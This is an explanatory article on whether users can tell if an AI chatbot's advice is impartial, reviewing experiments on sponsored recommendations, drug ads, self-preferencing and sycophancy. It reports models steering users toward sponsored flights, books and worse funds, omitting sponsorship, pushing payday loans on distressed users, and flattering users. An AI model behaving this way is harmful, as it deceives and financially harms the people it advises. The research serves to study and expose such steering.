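A saver estimating how likely her chatbot is to be honest will probably start with how it comes across. It discusses both funds calmly, gives reasons for and against each, and has no visible stake in her choice. This is evidence that it is impartial only if impartial chatbots look this way more often than steered ones do.

Suppose a user starts out thinking her chatbot is equally likely to be impartial or steered. Suppose also that 95 of every 100 impartial chatbots look impartial, but so do 90 of every 100 steered ones. If hers looks impartial, the probability that it is impartial is 95 out of 185, which is about 51%, barely higher than the 50% she started with.

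More signs of the same strength would help if they were independent, but she would need eight of them to get above 60%. A calm tone and a balanced list of reasons probably aren't independent, since both can come from the same training.

She would learn more from a chatbot that looked biased. On the same figures, 5 impartial chatbots and 10 steered ones look biased, so a chatbot that gushes about Fund B has only a one in three chance of being impartial. Appearances can therefore help her spot a chatbot that steers her clumsily, but looking impartial does little to rule out skilful steering.

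Looking balanced could even count against an adviser. If Fund A is clearly better, an impartial adviser might say so bluntly and seem one-sided. A chatbot instructed to sell Fund B would do better to present the choice as close and then recommend B. Suppose 90% of impartial chatbots and 95% of those instructed to sell a particular fund looked balanced. A balanced answer would then lower a user's probability that the chatbot is impartial from 50% to 49%.

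These percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to expect the real ones to be close together.

### Why machines look impartial

A broker who earns a secret commission has to hide it, and some do so badly. They sound too eager, or change the subject when a client asks about charges. A chatbot has no facial expressions and earns no salary, and its tone need not change when it discusses a fund that pays its operator. It can also produce a tidy list of pros and cons for almost any recommendation.

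Developers train chatbots to seem impartial. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company uses rewards to train its chatbot, Claude, to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and to "come across as thoughtful and fair". Anthropic also trains Claude to be objective, not only to seem so. But a firm that builds its own chatbot on such a model also gets the fair-minded tone, and can then instruct the chatbot to recommend Fund B.

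### The machine heuristic

Many people also assume that a machine is more objective and precise than a person, a mental shortcut that researchers call the positive machine heuristic. The same person can also hold the negative machine heuristic, which is the assumption that machines lack human judgment.

*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the two assumptions with 291 American adults. Participants saw news headlines in simulated social media posts, labelled as checked by either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Some fact-checks cited evidence against the post, some pointed to suspicious wording, and some gave no explanation. Participants' trust in a fact-check depended on how strongly it brought each assumption to mind. On average, they trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally because the two assumptions offset each other, according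 to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*.

Participants thought AI was good at spotting telltale wording and people were better at weighing evidence from several sources. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, told Penn State that AI can be much better than people at sifting such evidence efficiently, "despite what people think". So the shortcut can be wrong about what machines do well. A more basic weakness is that it applies to machines in general, so people who use it to judge impartiality will trust a steered chatbot as much as an impartial one.

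People's impressions of a machine can also change even if the machine stays the same. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI systems and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. Half answered about the human recruiters first, and AI looked better to this group, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. Stoeckel warned that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could dwell on human failings without showing that a particular system is fair. A chatbot's operator could do this by reminding savers how many brokers work on commission.

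### Do people choose machines because they seem impartial?

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested this directly. Their participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. The researchers then paired them and asked each one whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. The person was a stranger who earned the same whatever happened. The algorithm imitated the choices of 506 people who had said in a survey what they thought was fair.

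In one version of the experiment, everyone also learned which of two paintings the others preferred. Trivial details like this can lead people to favour those who share their taste, so if participants valued the algorithm for its impartiality, they should have chosen it more often in this version. But they chose it almost as often without this information (63.3% of the time) as with it (63.9%). They had noticed the risk of bias, because revealing the paintings lowered their satisfaction with the decisions by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

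Participants who thought people find it hard to be unbiased were a little more likely to choose the algorithm, which is weak evidence that impartiality mattered to some of them. Most participants preferred the algorithm, but they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer, even after Chugunova and Luhan accounted for what each decision gave them.

Other researchers have used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. For *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), researchers at University College Dublin offered 626 people 10 cents out of a dollar. Of those who believed the offer came from an AI, 49.2% accepted it, compared with 37.5% of those who believed it came from a person.

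The paper's explanation is that people see AI as driven by reason and respond by being more calculating themselves. In an earlier part of the study, 100 people rated either a typical AI or a typical person on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average was 8.35 for the AI and 4.33 for the person. The paper concedes that people might instead expect less fairness from a machine or see less ill will in its offers. Under any of these explanations, some people took a bad deal from a machine that they would probably have refused from a person.

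It is unclear how general this effect is. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues) found that players mostly treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when a person received the algorithm's earnings. This suggests that people care who is behind a machine once they know that somebody is, but the saver doesn't know that anyone earns money from her choice of fund.

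### Suspicion of machines

Some studies find a bias in the opposite direction. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) showed people justifications for moral and other choices, written by people or language models. Participants guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but right less than 75% of the time. They agreed less often with justifications they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. Without this bias they might have liked the models' justifications fairly well, since they preferred them in especially difficult moral cases.

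In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people judged it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a human's, which is in some tension with the Dublin result. Politics also matters. The University of Colorado's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports two large experiments in the United States and Britain in which AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the news outlet's reputation.

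General suspicion of machines is no better than general faith in them for finding out whether a particular chatbot is impartial. If the saver lowers her trust in everything machines write, she lowers it equally for honest and steered advice.

### What a warning of bias does

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, varied how impartial a chatbot seemed without changing the chatbot. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

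Before the conversation, participants saw one of the following:

- no message
- a general caution that AI systems can still be biased despite their developers' efforts
- a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed
- a strong warning, which added facts about political donations and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party

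The researchers measured agreement with the mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Without a message, the conversation reduced agreement by an average of 1.20 points. The reduction was 0.93 points after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one, or 23% and 28% smaller. The general caution made no detectable difference. People seem to disregard a general warning that an AI may be biased unless they are told that it is biased against them.

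Democrats read warnings that the chatbot leaned right, and Republicans read warnings that it leaned left. Every fact in the warnings was true, but the two groups formed opposite impressions of the same model with the same instructions. Both groups lost confidence, with no significant difference between them, so the loss can't have been a response to how the chatbot actually leaned.

The transcripts show that people who read the strong warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more than the others. Afterwards, they were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

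Because the chatbot was arguing for the experts' view, the warnings also kept some people from correcting their mistakes. Without a message, 34.4% of participants gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. Readers who doubt the economists on some of the six topics will consider this loss smaller. But a saver who has read an alarming article about hidden commissions might likewise ignore an honest chatbot's good advice to buy the cheaper fund.

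The unwarned group was also wrong about the chatbot's neutrality. It seemed neutral enough to change many people's minds, but it had a hidden instruction to steer every conversation in one direction. It happened to steer people toward the experts' view, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have noticed if it had steered them away from it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison caution that they tested one short conversation with one family of models. The warnings they tested were political, so telling users about an adviser's commercial interests may work differently.

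### How developers measure political even-handedness

Developers have started to publish evidence that their models are politically fair. Anthropic's test gives a model two requests that take opposing sides of a topic, such as arguing for Republican healthcare policy and arguing for Democratic healthcare policy. Another model judges whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The company used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics and released the test so that others could run it.

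Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the main grading, which is an obvious worry, but Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok scored slightly higher than it did. OpenAI's GPT-5, which Anthropic also tried as a grader, agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 differed most over the answers of Meta's Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, so even an automated grader can mistake a neutral manner for fair treatment.

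OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five differently slanted ones on each of 100 topics. OpenAI used another of its own models to grade the responses for faults such as one-sided coverage and political opinions that the tested model presented as its own. It found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased.

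The *Washington Post* got much less reassuring results with a different method. It asked newer models political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and had a reporter record whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports the figures, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions.

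| Developer | Even-handedness score in Anthropic's test | Answers giving both sides in the *Post*'s test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 93% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 27% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 57% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 17% (GPT-5.5) |

The models changed between the tests, but the difference in method probably explains more of the gap. A model can do well in Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for either side, yet still give only one side's arguments when asked a direct question. The 30-word limit also left little room for balance, though Gemini still gave balanced answers. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and other measures might give quite different results.

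Presenting both sides equally is not always impartial. A chatbot that gave the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves as much space as the opposing view would look balanced, but most academic economists would think it had misled the user.

### Fair to both parties, but not to both funds

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure political fairness, the saver would learn little from it about commissions. If Anthropic's test were adapted to her two funds, her chatbot could get a perfect score by writing an equally detailed and well-supported case for each. It would still recommend Fund B when she asked which one to buy.

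A firm's reasons for being fair about politics may also not extend to money. Political bias can annoy a large share of a chatbot's customers and, in the United States, the government. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A developer in that position has a commercial interest in being, or at least looking, politically neutral, while the saver's operator has a commercial interest in selling Fund B.

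The tests also leave out much of what a sponsor could influence. OpenAI excluded answers that depend on web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. Those are the answers that planted reviews are most likely to affect.

An average can also hide a bias on one subject. In the *Post*'s test, Grok gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones, but on trans rights it took only a right-leaning position, which matched Elon Musk's public stance. The Decoder infers that someone deliberately intervened on that topic. One answer is weak evidence for that, but a sponsor would want a chatbot to behave this way, answering most questions normally and firmly pushing a position on the one that matters to the sponsor.

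### One model, millions of answers

Outsiders can test machines far more thoroughly than human advisers. A brokerage with 500 brokers has 500 people to investigate, and questioning one of them reveals little about the others. A broker would also soon get suspicious if a tester kept returning with nearly the same question. When a chatbot uses the same model and instructions for everyone, a tester can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing one detail at a time.

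Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers used this advantage to study six language models. They gave the models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared just over 148,000 texts with the positions of the parties in parliament. Nobody could have tested a human political adviser on that scale. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that no model clearly favoured any one party, but that Grok differed markedly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

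Large samples can expose subtle steering. Suppose a commission raises the share of conversations in which a chatbot recommends Fund B from 50% to 60%. No single saver could notice this, but a tester who ran about 400 conversations with the commission and 400 without it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If testing of this kind were routine, the appearance of impartiality would become better evidence. In the original example, 90% of steered chatbots looked impartial. Suppose testers publicly exposed 60% of those and never accused an honest chatbot by mistake. Only 36% of steered chatbots would then still look impartial, and a saver who started at even odds could be about 73% confident that an impartial-looking chatbot was honest. Almost all of that increase in confidence would come from the testing rather than from the chatbot's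 manner.

The testers would have to examine the version she uses, though. Anthropic notes that businesses building on Claude don't have to follow its standards for political even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values. So a good result for Claude on Anthropic's own site may not apply to another firm's savings chatbot, even one built on the same model. Political bias is also easier to test for than a secret commission, because anyone can look up what the Swedish parties stand for, but not which funds pay the chatbot's operator.

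## Whether machines' advice changes when interests conflict

Outsiders who don't know which funds pay a chatbot's operator can still test the underlying model by acting as the operator. In 2026, several groups of researchers did this by writing standing instructions or inserting advertisements, so they knew who stood to gain, and then watching what the models recommended. These experiments show how a model responds to an operator that wants to steer its users, but they don't measure how many operators want to.

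### Sponsored flights

*Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. In the main experiment, the model worked as an assistant on a flight-booking site. A customer asked for a flight to Mumbai that day, and the model saw two options with similar schedules, one from a sponsoring airline for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $699. The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at those prices it cost 1.7 to 3 times as much.

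The instruction to favour sponsors was mild. In one version, the model was asked to prioritise displaying flights from three sponsoring airlines. In another, it was asked to try to guide customers toward them, and a third mentioned company guidelines that recommended favouring them. In no version was the model told to hide the cheaper flight or disregard the customer's interests. The choice of wording made no significant difference.

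A large majority of the models recommended the expensive flight over the cheap one, but some did so much more often than others. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time. When the researchers said that the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

The researchers also gave the models hints about the customer's income. A well-off customer might be a neurosurgeon who wanted to see a concert in Mumbai, and a poorer one might be a warehouse worker whose younger sibling needed help. Most models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Asking the models to reason before they answered tended to widen the gap. But the poorer customers also had more pressing reasons to travel, so income may not explain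 the whole difference.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best one, when a wealthy traveller might pay more for a better airline. The researchers chose the sponsors at random, which weakens this objection because the sponsored airline was no more likely to be the better one. However, the sponsored ticket was always the expensive one, and a model could have treated the high price as a sign of quality. Sponsoring the cheaper ticket instead, with prices unchanged, would have shown whether the models were responding to the sponsorship or the price.

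In a further test, Wu and colleagues told the models that the booking site would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on sponsored tickets, and also varied how much money the customer had. The models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission, perhaps partly because many already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. Still, the result suggests that most of them favoured sponsors because of the instruction, without working out how much the site would earn.

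### Steering without lying

Wu and colleagues looked for seven kinds of behaviour, including recommending an overpriced product. Four others could occur when a customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. The model might bring up the sponsored flight anyway, describe it more favourably, or omit its price or the sponsorship. The last two were promoting a paid study service to someone whose maths problem the model could solve itself, and payday loans to someone in financial trouble. Payday loans are short-term loans at very high interest, which can trap borrowers in debt.

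The table gives some results for four models. The flight figures come from trials in which the models reasoned first, and each range covers poorer and richer customers.

| Model | Described the sponsored flight more favourably, once it had mentioned it | Left out the sponsorship, once it had mentioned the flight | Promoted an unneeded study service | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
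| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–43% | 81–84% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 65–74% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0–1% |

No model did well on everything. Claude 4.5 Opus never talked up the sponsored flight and almost never recommended a payday lender, but when it mentioned that flight, it didn't tell the customer it was sponsored. GPT-5.1 never pushed the study service, but it interrupted about 94% of bookings to bring up the sponsored flight.

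The researchers found no false statements about the flights in any of the replies, so a customer who checked those statements would have found no errors. But across all the models, replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time and the sponsorship 65% of the time.

The payday loan results are the most troubling. Users wrote that their rent was due, that they couldn't afford a younger brother's insulin or that they had gambled away their savings. The models were instructed to promote two lenders only when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models in this test recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time.

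### Repeating the experiments

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the study on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also in the original study. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, noticeably less than in the original study. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies.

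Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in every one of 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs. These counts came from a search for words such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would also have counted as promotion. Maier and colleagues read 30 random replies and put this error below 2%. With so small a sample, the true share could be as high as about 10% even if none of the 30 was a warning, but the rate of promotion would still be very high.

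The second team also found that small programming choices could greatly change the results. Their first flight test gave a rate of 4.7% instead of the expected 65% or so, because the model grading the replies reached its word limit before giving a verdict. Another error made models appear to leave out the sponsorship 3% of the time, when the corrected average was about 70%. Both errors made the models look much better than they should have. The team reproduced the general finding, but the exact percentages for particular models are less certain.

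### Advertisements for drugs

Researchers led by Mahmud Omar tested whether an advertisement could change a model's advice without any instruction from an operator. Shryock (2026) describes their paper, "Ad-verse Effects" (*The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. The researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, sometimes placing a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement immediately before the case. This is a cleaner comparison than the flight experiment because only the advertisement changed.

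When the models had to choose among four named drugs, they chose the advertised one 35.0% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. So when the advertisement was shown, it caused at least a quarter of the recommendations for that drug (12.6 out of 47.6). In four combinations of model and case, the rate went from 0% to 100%.

The advertisements mostly shifted the models' choice among medically appropriate treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. That makes the harm smaller, though two appropriate drugs can still differ in price and side effects, and the researchers did not study what patients or doctors did with the advice. It also makes the influence harder to detect, since a doctor reviewing the answer would see a reasonable recommendation. The saver's chatbot is in a similar position if both funds suit her.

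Models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of the written answers that the researchers checked for such mentions, but they often repeated its content. According to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026), answers that chose the advertised drug included 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers.

As with the flights, the results varied widely by developer. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that in an earlier version of the paper, Google's models shifted most and Anthropic's comparatively little. Inc. Russia puts the average shifts at 29.8 percentage points for Google, 10.9 for OpenAI and about 2 for Anthropic.

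### How close the experiments are to real chatbots

ChatGPT's advertisements work differently from those in these experiments. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) identifies only one audit of advertising in a working chatbot, which found that ChatGPT shows ads separately, below its answers. The experiments therefore show what could happen if OpenAI, or any firm that builds on its models, let sponsors add material to the instructions or text that the model reads, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT's ads influence its advice.

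Some ads already reach models through the outside tools that AI agents often use to look things up. The owner of such a tool, such as a shopping site's search service, can include paid items in the results. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. The practice is rare so far, at least on servers that outsiders can inspect. But only 9.3% of the ads they collected carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42% disclosed nothing about their commercial nature. When an ad is unlabelled, even a model that would have passed a warning on to the user has none to pass on.

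Pouryousef and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which sponsored tags, list position and promotional wording changed which products and tools agents chose. An advertiser might therefore influence what an agent buys without the firm that runs the agent knowing.

### Favouring the company that made the model

A developer may also benefit from its model's advice when no sponsor or separate operator is involved. The clearest tests come from programming, where a model often has to choose between its developer's service and a rival's.

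*The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments in which coding agents wrote software that needed to call an AI model. When free to choose a toolkit, Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. This could be innocent, since a model may have had more training on its maker's toolkit and so write better code with it.

The experimenters then told each agent that the rival's product was better. Codex mostly switched, but Claude kept choosing Anthropic at about the same rate. Claude's behaviour is harder to excuse, because a user who wanted the better product wouldn't get it. In a related test, models that had to design a system for evaluating answers tended to give themselves the most important judging role.

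Other studies have found effects ranging from trivial to serious. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of this research, cites one in which models ranked their owners' AI products about 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified, equivalent to moving a product up one place in every fifth list. Another study, on code generation, found that seven models systematically preferred certain providers, and identified cases in which a model silently replaced a service the user had asked for. The review found only two relevant studies on consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering, though that may only be because few people have looked for it.

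Models may also favour their makers' industry. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked for advice in several fields repeatedly ranked AI as the best option. A high ranking isn't necessarily a mistake, because AI might be the best thing to study or invest in. But someone who asks a chatbot which industry to invest in should know that its maker is in the AI industry.

The interests of a developer's home country can also affect answers. *DeepSeek for healthcare* found that DeepSeek's Chinese model called traditional Chinese medicine a "treasure of the Chinese nation" and left out its documented risks. Such an answer could come from the developer's rules or from the model's training text, and it is hard to know which. *Do language models favor their home countries* (2025) calls for new methods to tell these causes apart. Research on commercial favouritism also needs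 such methods, since a preference for Anthropic's toolkit could come from a deliberate decision or from training data that contains many of Anthropic's manuals.

### How rewarding approval teaches agreement

Flattery can come from training a chatbot to give answers that graders like. In a common method, graders compare pairs of answers to the same question. The developer uses their choices to build a reward model, a second system that scores the chatbot's answers during training by how much graders would like them.

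Suppose the saver says she is leaning toward Fund B when Fund A is better for her. One possible answer tells her so, and another compliments her choice. Graders prefer the honest answer if they spot the problem with Fund B, but only 40% of them do. The other 60% prefer the compliment. In the usual statistical model, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a grader prefers the compliment, so the compliment scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

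If the chatbot learned only to get the highest score, it would compliment her every time, even though 40% of graders disliked that answer. Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the strength of the penalty is *β*, training multiplies the odds of the compliment by *e* to the power 0.41/*β*. With *β* = 0.1, that is a factor of about 58, so a chatbot that originally complimented her half the time would do so 98% of the time after training.

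The developer's other choices can strengthen this habit. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic (inclined to agree with or flatter the user). *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), which cites their work, argues that agreeing with users is not the same as deferring to sources. If so, a chatbot trained not to flatter users might still be misled by planted reviews.

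Euronews (2025) reports a test of how often models go along with a false premise. Researchers gave them illogical requests about medicines, such as ones that treated Tylenol and acetaminophen as different drugs, although Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. The GPT models complied 100% of the time, even though they had the information needed to spot the error. A Llama model designed to withhold medical advice complied 42% of the time. When the researchers told the models they could refuse illogical requests and asked them to recall the relevant facts first, the GPT models rejected 94% of the misleading requests.

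The improvement shows that the models had the information they needed but did not use it until someone gave them permission to disagree. But the requests were for a piece of work rather than an opinion, so the test measured compliance more than flattery. A chatbot might be more or less critical when a user asks whether her plan is good.

### Obedience and interests

View from the Wing makes the more general objection that the flight experiments show only that models follow instructions. Following instructions is usually good, and a model that ignored its operator could be much less safe. On this view, the interest in Fund B belongs to the operator of the saver's chatbot, not to the chatbot itself.

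There is some evidence that the models are not strongly committed to the sponsor's profits. Most models in the flight experiment recommended fewer sponsored flights when Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling them to act only in the customer's interests. In Maier and colleagues' replication, a customer could nearly eliminate the sponsored recommendations just by asking for a neutral comparison table first. A strongly committed model's recommendations would presumably not change so easily.

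But obedience can't explain all the results. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it much less often after any added instruction, including one to serve only the company. In the payday loan test, the models were allowed to promote the lenders only for the user's benefit, so an obedient model that correctly identified the dangers of these loans should usually have left them out, as Claude 4.5 Opus did. In the drug experiment, the advertisement contained no request to recommend anything. Different models responded differently to the same words, so training must have shaped their behavior.

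The objection is also partly about what counts as an interest. If having an interest requires wanting something, these experiments provide no evidence that models have any. But an instruction to favour a sponsor clearly pushes the advice toward someone else's benefit, which is what matters to a user.

Blame does depend on whether a model was following an instruction. If the operator gave the instruction, the operator is mainly to blame. Wu and colleagues accordingly want websites, as well as model developers, to be held responsible for what the websites' chatbots do. The developer shares the blame if it sold a model that will recommend a payday lender to someone who can't afford insulin. When a drug advertisement changes a model's advice without any instruction, the responsibility lies more with whoever let the advertisement into the text the model reads and with the developer that failed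 to test for the effect.

Suppose each fund is equally likely to be better for the saver, and her chatbot always recommends Fund B when it is better. If the chatbot also recommends Fund B 83% of the time when Fund A is better, which was Grok 4.1 Fast's rate for the expensive flight, a recommendation of Fund B is right only 55% of the time. At the 47% average for the open-weight models, it is right 68% of the time. These figures are the same whether the chatbot was following an instruction, had read an advertisement or had picked up the habit in training.

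The cause of the problem affects how long it will last and who can find it. An operator can add or remove an instruction overnight, and an auditor can read it. A habit from training stays with the model in every business that uses it, even those that give it honest instructions, and an auditor who reads only the instructions will miss it.

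## Whether users notice biased advice and correct for it

A saver can correct for bias in her chatbot's advice only if she knows the advice is biased. She might notice this herself, or somebody might tell her, in which case she still has to decide how much less to believe. Researchers have recently tested whether people making small but real choices can notice biased advice, and whether they can adjust for it once they are told.

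### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

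Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. A second was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third was also instructed to persuade but came with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, and a fourth was instructed to persuade and to hide what it was doing.

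Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
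| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect on which books people chose, whether on a search page or in a chat, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them had a large effect. More than half of the people who picked a sponsored book with the openly persuading chatbot would probably have picked something else with the neutral one.

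Only 22.3% of people who used that chatbot reported any bias, though those who did usually identified the sponsored books correctly. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% reported bias, not far above the roughly 10% that the scores imply for the neutral chatbot. However, the version that hid its intent also sold far fewer sponsored books.

The models' tactics help explain why so few people noticed. The models rarely invented anything. They wrote much longer descriptions of the sponsored books, and gave the others flat summaries or added caveats. Conversations with more caveats and flat summaries ended in a sponsored choice more often. Enthusiastic praise was almost universal but had no clear link with success. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics, so they can't be sure which ones worked. But underselling is harder to spot than a sales pitch, because a customer has to know the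 other books to recognise it.

The labels and warning may have helped slightly. The share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a fall of about 12 points. The detection score for this group is probably too low, since participants might not think of a promotion labelled "Sponsored" as bias. More than half of them still chose a sponsored book after the researchers had told them the chatbot would promote some titles.

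It is harder to say whether the steering hurt anyone. When participants could trade their book for a dollar, only about a third kept the book, and this share didn't differ reliably between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a persuading chatbot, so most of those who had first kept the book still did. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, but people who had never read a fair description of the other books couldn't know what they had missed.

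### Two funds, one of them always worse

Nobody can say that a reader picked the wrong novel. To avoid this problem, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice between two funds with a right answer. Each participant had an income of 100 units in each of six periods and decided how much of it to invest every time. Both funds followed the same invented share index, but their fees differed. If someone invests *x* each period, a fund takes a commission *β* out of every payment and a fraction *α* of the final value, leaving

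(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) × *M*,

where *M* depends only on how the index moves. Since *M* is the same for both funds, the better fund is the one with the larger (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*), whatever the market does.

One fund charged a commission of 2 units plus 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units plus 3%. The 9% fund is better for someone investing less than about 66.7 units, and the 3% fund is better for someone investing more. For example, investing 50 units gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 in the 9% fund and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 in the 3% fund, while investing 100 gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18. Participants earned more if they chose the better fund.

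Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better of two funds. Others first consulted an adviser with instructions or a commission to promote one fund, which the researchers picked at random.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
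| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutrally presented chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The underlying model, GPT-5 mini, identified the better fund 99% of the time when asked directly, so incompetence doesn't explain the bad advice.

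Disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference. The researchers told participants that another person, playing the bank, would receive a bonus if they chose a particular fund, but did not say which one. Participants could have guessed that the chatbot was recommending that fund, but few seem to have acted on such a suspicion. Perhaps more would have if the disclosure had named the fund, but the experiment did not test this.

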